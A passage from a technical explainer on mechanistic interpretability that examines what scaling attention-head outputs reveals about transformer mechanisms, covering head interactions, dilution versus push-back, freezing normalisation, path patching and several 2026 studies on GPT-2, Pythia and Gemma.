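Scaling head 1 in the example makes the interaction larger. With $x=\alpha$, the logit differences are:

| α | Head 2 off (y = 0) | Head 2 on (y = 1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −4.5 |

The last column is the effect of raising the multiplier from 0 to $\alpha$ with head 2 on, minus the same effect with head 2 off. It grows in proportion to $\alpha$ because the formula contains the product $xy$.

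Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a general version of this rule:

$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head. The matrix $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the function that later layers apply to the residual stream. It describes how much the effect of moving the stream in one direction changes when the stream also moves in another. If the curvature stays the same, doubling either $\delta_M$ or $\delta_B$ doubles the interaction.

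To test this, the team gradually moved the outputs of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and the size of the interaction grew roughly linearly with distance. They never amplified a head beyond its normal output, where the curvature may be different, so extending the line to $\alpha=3$ or $\alpha=10$ would be risky.

The interaction is zero if the head's output does not change, if nothing else changes, or if later layers add the effects of the two changes. It is also usually small when the two prompts are very similar. On a test of subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by NIE and by PIE gave nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.996). On the naming task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used new ones. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15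 with new names. The interaction therefore depends on the comparison prompt as well as the head.

Interactions are rare in small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from hand-written code. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found almost none in 99 of 129 such models, because Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Researchers use these models to test interpretability methods, so a method that finds the right components in them may do worse on a trained model.

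### One multiplier shows one slice

A one-multiplier experiment on clean prompts leaves head 2 on, so it produces only one column of the table above. An experimenter would see the logit difference fall in a straight line from 2 to 0.5 and might conclude that head 1 works against the right answer. They could not tell from those numbers that head 1 raises the logit difference when head 2 is off.

The shape of the curve also does not show whether the head interacts with the rest of the model. If $a$ is the vector that the head normally writes, the bend in its scaling curve depends on $a^{\top}Ha$, the curvature along $a$, while the interaction depends on the curvature between $a$ and the change in the rest of the model. In the table, both columns are straight even though the interaction is large. By contrast, the formula $L=3\alpha-0.5\alpha^2+2y$ gives a curve that peaks at $\alpha=3$ with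 no interaction, since head 2 adds 2 at every multiplier.

So far, head 2 has stayed fixed while head 1 changed. If head 2 comes later and reads the output of head 1, it may change too. Suppose its output equals that of head 1, so that $y=\alpha$. The logit difference becomes

$$L=3\alpha-1.5\,\alpha^2$$

This is still 1.5 in the unmodified model ($\alpha=1$), but it now peaks there and falls to 0 at $\alpha=2$ and −4.5 at $\alpha=3$. So the same head can produce a rising line, a falling line or a peak, depending on what head 2 does.

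Similar problems arise when experimenters change several heads at once. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the naming circuit by replacing their outputs with those from the corrupted prompt, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If the effects added up, ablating all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but the measured drop was 3.68. The 118 heads evidently help while the circuit is intact and push the model towards the wrong name once it is ablated.

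L10H7's average effect also changes sign, from −1.25 in the intact model to +0.27 after ablation of the three main name movers. A researcher who scaled L10H7 in the intact model would probably find that the head hurts performance, but could not generalise this finding to a model with weaker name movers.

The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied also interact. Where two neurons carried most of a true-or-false verdict, changing both affected later components more than changing either alone, and at low doses the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. When the researchers changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

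### Different mechanisms, the same curve

Suppose an experimenter measures a behaviour at multipliers of 1, 3 and 9 and gets 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. These values fit the earlier dilution formula, $3\alpha/(9+\alpha^2)$, in which normalisation weakens the context signal as the head's output grows. They fit another formula equally well:

$$0.15+\frac{\alpha}{6}-\frac{\alpha^2}{60}$$

This could describe a head whose direct effect grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while the opposition from later heads grows with its square. The two formulas differ at other multipliers:

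| α | Dilution | Opposing response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.19 | −1.10 |

A precise measurement at $\alpha=5$ would rule out at least one of them. A result of 0.44 would rule out this formula for opposition, but opposition could take another form. For example, adding $0.0039(\alpha-1)(\alpha-3)(\alpha-9)$ to the second formula lowers its value at 5 to 0.44 and leaves its values at the other three measured points unchanged.

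More measurements cannot solve the problem completely. Suppose the head contributes $\alpha/3$ directly and a later head subtracts

$$\frac{\alpha^3}{3\,(9+\alpha^2)}$$

The net effect is then $3\alpha/(9+\alpha^2)$ at every multiplier. The opposing head subtracts only 0.03 at $\alpha=1$, but at $\alpha=9$ it subtracts 2.7 from a direct contribution of 3. Dilution and opposition now produce the same curve, so an experimenter could tell them apart only by measuring something else, such as the later head's output.

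Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that the available tests cannot separate an equivalence class. They compare it to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. In the same way, finer steps in $\alpha$ repeat one kind of test with greater precision. (Joint and path-specific interventions, which the next section covers, are different kinds of test.)

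By the same argument, a steadily rising curve does not prove that a head implements a mechanism. Any head whose output happens to point slightly towards the right answer can raise that answer's logit if the multiplier is large enough. If the head adds 0.01 to the logit difference in the unmodified model and later layers do not react, its contribution grows linearly with the multiplier and reaches 1 at $\alpha=100$. The head would still be irrelevant to how the model normally answers.

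A falling curve also does not refute the claim that a head supports a behaviour. Dilution, a rival token and a saturating benefit can all reverse the effect of a head that helps at its normal strength. In Llama, for instance, binding weakened when Floro and Benedetto blocked the chosen heads, which is evidence that the heads support binding in the unmodified model. The drop between $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=3$ does not cancel that evidence.

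Measurements close to $\alpha=1$ are more informative about normal operation because they disturb the rest of the model less. But even with a small change, the experiment measures the head's effect given what the other heads are doing. For a head such as L9H6, that effect can have the opposite sign to the head's effect on its own.

### What a flat curve means

A flat curve suggests, but does not prove, that a component does not matter. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) report a flat curve for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive an unusually large share of attention. In one experiment on Stable Diffusion 3, a model that generates images by removing noise in steps, they multiplied the attention given to a sink by factors from 1 down to 0, and softmax redistributed the freed attention among the other tokens. The match between image and prompt, as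 scored by the image-text model CLIP, hardly changed at any factor.

This sweep is weaker evidence than it seems. Wu and Summa treat a change of less than 0.002 in the CLIP score as negligible, but their sweep used only 32 prompts. At complete suppression, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0034 to +0.0025, so the loss could exceed that margin. The sweep may also have targeted the wrong token. To confirm that the intervention had removed the attention, they checked the first token in the sequence, which is the strongest sink less than 0.2% of the time. If the sweep acted on that token, it barely tested sinks.

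A separate experiment supports their conclusion better. On 553 prompts, they found each head's strongest sink at each step and removed the attention to it in one layer. The CLIP score changed by −0.0005 (interval −0.0017 to +0.0007), which is within the margin. But this compares only two strengths, normal and zero. Neither experiment increased attention to sinks, so even if the score is flat below the normal strength, it could still rise or fall above it.

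Other measures of the same images did change. On 64 prompts, Wu and Summa removed attention to either the strongest sink or a random token. Removing the sink scored 0.347 on a scale of visual difference from the original image, while removing the random token scored 0.053. The sinks therefore affected how the images looked, even though the images still matched the prompts. A model trained to predict human preferences also scored the images lower after the researchers removed sinks than after they removed equally many random tokens. The difference was 0.005 when they removed 10 and 0.020 when they removed 50.

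A flat curve can also come from redundancy. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) describes ablations in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity data. Researchers ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known relationships between genes, then removed up to 50 of the top ones. The model's score on a gene-perturbation test did not change significantly (0.704 to 0.701). Replacing the attention patterns of top-ranked heads with uniform ones and removing the MLP outputs from three layers also made no significant difference.

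The paper argues that consistent results from three kinds of intervention make it unlikely that the relevant information is concentrated in a few heads. That is reasonable, but the remaining 274 heads could have made up for the missing ones. It is also odd that removing three layers' MLP outputs left the score at exactly 0.704. The test may be insensitive to what happens in those layers, which would make a flat result for the heads less informative too. A null result would be much more convincing after checking that an intervention known to hurt the model lowers the score.

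### The case for scaling anyway

Scaling is a good first experiment because it needs no training, and each additional multiplier requires only another run of the model. Huang's main experiment, which measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on several sets of prompts, took 199 seconds on an ordinary Apple processor. Methods that test combinations of heads need far more computation, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs.

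Scaling a head by several multipliers also tests an explanation more strictly than a single ablation does. If a head contributes a fixed amount to a logit difference, we can predict the logit difference at $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=2$ before measuring it. A failed prediction rules out that explanation, even if it does not identify the right one.

Controls can show that an effect is specific to the chosen heads. Huang used half of the copying problems to pick the five heads whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right answer, and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five. The random-head control in *Cultural Binding Heads* gave a similar result, though only with attention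 blocked.

Separate test data matter here because the design is somewhat circular, as Floro and Benedetto acknowledge. They selected heads that distinguish prompts with the associated group from those without it, then tested whether those heads affect the same distinction. The random controls reduce this concern but cannot remove it.

Comparing the chosen heads with random ones also doesn't show whether the chosen heads are specific to the task. Changing Huang's five heads lowered performance on addition as well as copying. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but random sets of heads often showed a similar gap (p = 0.078), and in a larger repeat of the experiment the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims that changing these heads affects copying more than changing random ones does, but not that these heads carry out the copying.

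That kind of claim is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants a model to refuse more jailbreaks needs a multiplier that works, whatever the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues object that without knowing why an intervention works, nobody can predict where it will stop working. For example, the multipliers that Yu and colleagues tuned on capital cities failed on other subjects, and nothing in the scaling results for capitals indicated that they would.

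## Experiments that separate the explanations

A second measurement or intervention can distinguish explanations that fit the same scaling curve. The table is for an experimenter who has found that the curve falls at large multipliers and wants to know why. Freezing a value means recording it while the unmodified model processes a prompt, then reusing it when the model processes the same prompt with a scaled head.

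| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Test | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival token | The target loses probability while its logit lead over a comparison token keeps rising | Record all logits at every multiplier | Damage to the model can lower the comparison token's logit |
| Dilution | The fall disappears when normalisation factors stay fixed | Freeze the factors | Later layers then receive oversized inputs |
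| Push-back | The fall disappears when later heads cannot respond | Freeze the later heads' outputs | Dilution can also act through those heads |
| Mixed prompts | The average turns but no single prompt's curve does | Plot each prompt separately | Single curves may turn beyond the tested range |
| Unfamiliar activations | The fall starts where activations leave their natural range | Measure that range on ordinary text before the sweep | Dilution also starts earlier for heads with large outputs |
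| Several jobs | The fall disappears when only the useful part of the output grows | Scale only what the head takes from the relevant token | A smaller total change reduces every kind of overshooting |

The tests for a rival token and for mixed prompts need only the logits for each prompt, so they require no extra runs. The experimenter should choose the comparison token before seeing the curve, because the choice can reverse the result, as in the earlier three-token example.

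Unfamiliar activations are harder to distinguish from dilution. Both explanations predict that a head with a large output will reach its peak effect at a small multiplier, so the position of the peak can't separate them. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 2 on one prompt and up to length 6 on ordinary text. The experimenter could triple the output, or replace it with a natural output of length 6 from a prompt with the same answer. Both changes lengthen the residual stream by a similar amount, so if only the tripled output weakens the behaviour, dilution is an unlikely cause. Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale has a similar purpose, since it marks where an activation reaches its value on a partner prompt.

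Several explanations can be true at once. A rival token acts at the output, so it can add to any distortion inside the network. To separate dilution from push-back, an experimenter can repeat the sweep with normalisation frozen, with later heads frozen, and with both frozen. If the two causes act separately, each freeze should remove part of the fall. If either freeze alone removes all of it, they probably act in sequence. For example, normalisation may weaken the signal that determines where a later head attends, and that head may then stop supporting the answer.

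In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed heads from GPT-2 small and, in separate tests, froze backup heads and normalisation. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference on the naming task only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the team also froze eight known backup heads at their normal outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had offset about two thirds of the total drop. With normalisation frozen instead, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average increase for other heads fell below zero. Normalisation and backup heads therefore both contributed, and freezing could separate their effects. Nobody has yet published the same test for a head scaled up until its effect reverses.

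### What freezing can get wrong

In the earlier dilution example, the product of the two signals is $3\alpha/(9+\alpha^2)$. If the experimenter freezes the normalisation factor at its value for $\alpha=1$, the product becomes $3\alpha/10$ and no longer falls. But at $\alpha=9$ the next layer receives a vector three times its usual length, which never happens in normal use. If a real model's behaviour still fell with the factor frozen, the oversized input could be the reason.

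Calculating slopes avoids this problem because the model runs normally, so no layer receives an unusual input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats normalisation factors as constants only during backpropagation, the step that calculates how a small change in each internal value would affect the outcome. In the example at $\alpha=5$, holding the factor constant changes the slope from −0.04 to +0.09, which shows that dilution causes the fall at that multiplier.

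The values used for the frozen normalisation factors also matter. According to *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), replacing all of GPT-2's factors at once with averages over several prompts broke the model beyond repair. Reusing each prompt's own factors is better for a sweep because it doesn't change the unmodified model's output. Experimenters could also repeat the sweep in the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues retrained to work without normalisation, although a retrained model may solve the task differently.

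Freezing later heads can remove useful responses as well as harmful ones. If the amplified head works by sending information to a later head, freezing the later head will flatten both the rise and the fall in the curve. The result supports push-back only if freezing removes the fall and leaves the rise. The experiment also needs a control in which random heads are frozen. When Gong and colleagues froze eight random heads after removing the name movers, the logit difference fell by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37.

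Replacement values can also cause damage themselves. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) reports that corrupting the inputs to two GPT-2 heads made a number less likely as the next token, but giving the heads inputs from a closely matched prompt had no effect. The corruption had evidently made unimportant heads look important.

### Path patching

Path patching measures how much of a head's effect travels by one route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the naming circuit in GPT-2 small, uses four runs:

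1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Do the same on a second prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sending head its output from the second prompt and freeze all other heads. Save what the receiving component would read.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver's input changed, and let the rest of the model respond.

The receiver can be a later head or the final residual stream. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) first measures the effect of each head's path to the logits, then looks for the heads that feed into those with the largest effects. The third step freezes heads but not MLPs, so an effect that passes through an MLP still counts as part of the path.

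A scaling experiment can multiply the sender's output in the third step, so it doesn't need the second prompt. In the earlier example, a head directly adds $2\alpha$ to the logit difference and a later head subtracts $12\,\sigma(\alpha-4)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 changes the total by only −0.2, but path patching can separately measure the two large effects that nearly cancel. The logit difference rises by 8 when the scaled signal reaches only the output and falls by 8.2 when it reaches only the later head.

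### Scaling two heads at once

An experimenter who suspects a particular later head can also give it a multiplier, $\beta$, and test several values of both. In the same example, the logit difference becomes $2\alpha-12\beta\,\sigma(\alpha-4)$:

| α | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 14.0 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

The first head's curve is a straight line when the later head is removed, still rises throughout when the later head is at half strength, and peaks and then falls when it is at full strength. If the heads acted independently, all three columns would change by the same amounts. Instead, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 adds 8 when $\beta=0$ but subtracts 0.2 when $\beta=1$, so the interaction is −8.2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this kind of effect within a common measure of a head's importance.

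A grid shows that the fall depends on the second head, but not how. The second head may oppose the first, or it may just increase the norm of the residual stream and dilute other signals. Repeating the grid with the second head replaced by an unrelated head whose output has the same norm would help distinguish these explanations.

Full grids soon require a lot of compute. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) describes a test of all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 small heads, with each head either present or absent. Testing five multipliers per head instead of two would require almost 10 million combinations. Head 5 in layer 5 and head 3 in layer 7 cooperated most strongly, together suppressing competing tokens in a way neither could alone.

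Gong and colleagues use less compute by measuring only the corners of the grid. They remove each candidate head once with the name movers present and once with them removed, then rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. To find heads that counteract the scaling, one could instead compare each candidate's effect at $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=5$, then run a full grid for the few heads whose effects change most.

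### A weak head or a different computation

A head that fails to help when amplified may still be too weak at the larger multiplier, or it may compute the wrong thing. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tried to distinguish the two in Pythia models on the naming task. Early in training, these models temporarily rank the repeated name above the correct one. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million parameters (160M) ranks the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing.

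Some heads already copy the repeated name at this stage. Replacing the outputs of 21 such heads with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80. The head that later suppresses the repeated name is barely active. It gives the second mention of that name 0.9% of its attention, compared with 93% at the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early suppressing head's output by 2, 4, 8 and 16. In the 160M model the logit difference rose from −0.753 to −0.744, −0.720, −0.655 and −0.535. They also replaced the head's query, key, value and output parameters with those from the end of training, and left the rest of the early model unchanged:

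| Change to the early model | 160M: logit difference | 160M: accuracy | 410M: logit difference | 410M: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.753 | 31.7% | −0.702 | 29.3% |
| Output multiplied by 16 | −0.535 | 36.3% | −0.590 | 32.7% |
| Parameters from the end of training | +0.849 | 68.7% | +1.876 | 89.3% |

The paper concludes that the early head is not a smaller version of the mature one. This is probably right, but the scaling result alone is weak evidence for it. The mature head's output pushes against the repeated name about 180 times as strongly as the early head's does, so a multiplier of 16 falls far short of the mature strength. The logit difference was also still rising, and at the rate of the last step it would reach zero at a multiplier of about 50.

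The attention figures are stronger evidence. Scaling leaves a head's attention unchanged, so no multiplier could make the early head read mainly from the second mention. The transplant could do this because it also replaced the query and key parameters.

As a control for the transplant, the researchers gave eight randomly chosen heads their mature parameters. This widened the gap between the early and mature logit differences by 5% in the 160M model and closed 11% of it in the 410M model. Transplanting only the suppressing head closed 35% of the gap in the 160M model and 68% in the 410M model. Also transplanting eight heads that promote the correct name raised the 410M figure to 88%, so suppression was only part of what the early model lacked.

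A separate experiment controlled for the size of the head's output by inserting the mature suppressing head's output directly into the early model, then doing the same with another mature head whose output had nearly the same length. The suppressing head improved the logit difference by 0.583 in the 160M model and 0.752 in the 410M model, while the control head changed it by +0.013 and −0.351. Adding a vector of the right length is therefore not enough to produce the improvement, so dilution is an unlikely cause. This control does not apply to the scaling sweep, where the equivalent would be to amplify an unrelated head until it adds a vector of the same length.

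The researchers also tested the direct route from the first MLP to the suppressing head in the finished models. In the 160M model, replacing the MLP's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name lowered the head's attention to the second mention from 93% to 68%. Adding the same change only to the head's input produced less than 0.1% of the effect on the logit difference and, in all three models tested, exactly zero effect on attention. This suggests that the first MLP influences the head through components in between. However, a different input would normally shift a head's attention at least slightly, so the edit may have missed the part of the input that controls attention.

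### Selecting heads by removal and recovery

Experimenters often choose heads by testing the effect of removing them, but the damage from removal can by itself make a head look important. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) also require that the heads' outputs can transfer the effect from one prompt to another. They gave Pythia-410M sequences with two symbols in different proportions, such as 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and measured the logit difference between the answers "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The effect to explain, $\Delta$, is the change in this logit difference between the two proportions.

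They score each set of heads in two ways:

$$\text{removal}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{removed}}|}{|\Delta|},\qquad \text{recovery}=1-\frac{|\Delta-G|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{removed}}$ is the effect that remains after setting the heads' outputs to zero. $G$ is the shift towards the opposite proportion's result after replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from that proportion. The search adds up to 12 heads, one at a time, each time choosing the head that gives the best average of the two scores.

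The number of heads depended on the order of the symbols. With the Bs first, one head scored 0.91 for removal and 0.97 for recovery. With the Cs first, 12 heads scored only 0.66 and 0.76. Random heads from the same layers scored below 0.08 in every order.

In pools of eight heads, 17% to 31% of the additions that the researchers checked lowered the combined score. Interference between heads could cause these drops, but so could the scoring formula. Recovery is 0.5 when $G$ is half of $\Delta$, 1 when $G$ equals $\Delta$, 0.5 again when $G$ is 1.5 times $\Delta$, and 0 when $G$ is twice $\Delta$. The score can therefore rise and then fall even if every added head pushes the model's preference further in the same direction. Plotting $G$ would show whether any added head moves the preference back.

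Li and colleagues also tested separately the effects of where a head attends and what it writes, which the parameter transplant doesn't distinguish. For representative heads in three of the four symbol orders, changing only what the head wrote gave recovery scores of 0.85 to 0.92, while changing only its attention gave 0.12 to 0.35. In the fourth order, changing only the attention gave a slightly higher score than changing only what the head wrote (0.72 against 0.61). An output multiplier can't reproduce a change in attention, so it may be a poor test of heads like the one in the fourth order.

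The selected heads also affected a more natural task, in which the model read 16 short reports and judged which of two states more of them supported. Removing eight heads chosen using only symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these heads may weigh the reports or may just help write "yes" or "no". They did not amplify any heads, so their method can identify candidates for a scaling experiment but does not predict the shape of the curve.

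### A component that peaks at zero

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a non-monotonic response inside Gemma3-27B. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the main setting, the model reported an injected thought in about 38% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. The experiment used steering rather than scaling attention heads, and no single head measurably influenced detection.

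To find important layers, the researchers replaced each MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. They then used transcoders, which approximate an MLP with a large set of simpler units called features, and ranked the features by how strongly they pushed the answer towards "No". They call the top 200 features "gates".

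The highest-ranked gate is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injected vector grows in either direction, so its activation forms an inverted V. This response is non-monotonic over the full range of strengths, but over positive strengths alone the activation only falls, whereas the behaviour to be explained strengthens under moderate amplification and then weakens.

When the researchers set the gates back to their normal values during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injected values in runs without an injection, detection rose to as much as 25.1%. The gates therefore control much of the model's answer, but not all of it.

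Earlier features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, become steadily more active as the vector grows in a particular direction. At a strength of 4, setting the carriers back to normal roughly doubled the main gate's activation, while features with weak links to the gate had little effect. Carriers with opposite preferred directions can explain the inverted V. Suppose one has activation $\max(0,s)$ at strength $s$, another has $\max(0,-s)$, and the gate's activation is

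$$10-2\max(0,s)-2\max(0,-s)$$

Both carriers respond monotonically to $s$, but the gate peaks at $s=0$. Monotonic responses upstream therefore do not rule out a peak downstream.

The evidence for the carriers is less specific than that for the gates. The researchers had to reset about 441,000 carriers to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, and an intervention that large may simply erase much of the injected signal.

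They also used a calculation that could help with scaling experiments. At any strength, the slope of the outcome $L$ is a sum over the features in one layer, apart from a small remainder that the features do not capture:

$$\frac{dL}{ds}\approx\sum_f \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{dA_f}{ds}$$

Each term multiplies how much feature $f$ affects the outcome by how quickly its activation $A_f$ changes with the strength $s$. Because both factors vary along the curve, the researchers add up the terms from zero to full strength. For "bread", the main gate again stood out. Replacing $s$ with a head's multiplier in the same sum would show which features start to outweigh the others where a curve turns down.

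Average detection rates hide large differences between concepts. Of 500 concepts, the model never detected 63 and detected 55 at least 90% of the time. The language model that judged the answers counted incoherent replies as failures to detect, which could lower the measured rate at high strengths. Measuring the gates directly, or the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, would not depend on the judge.
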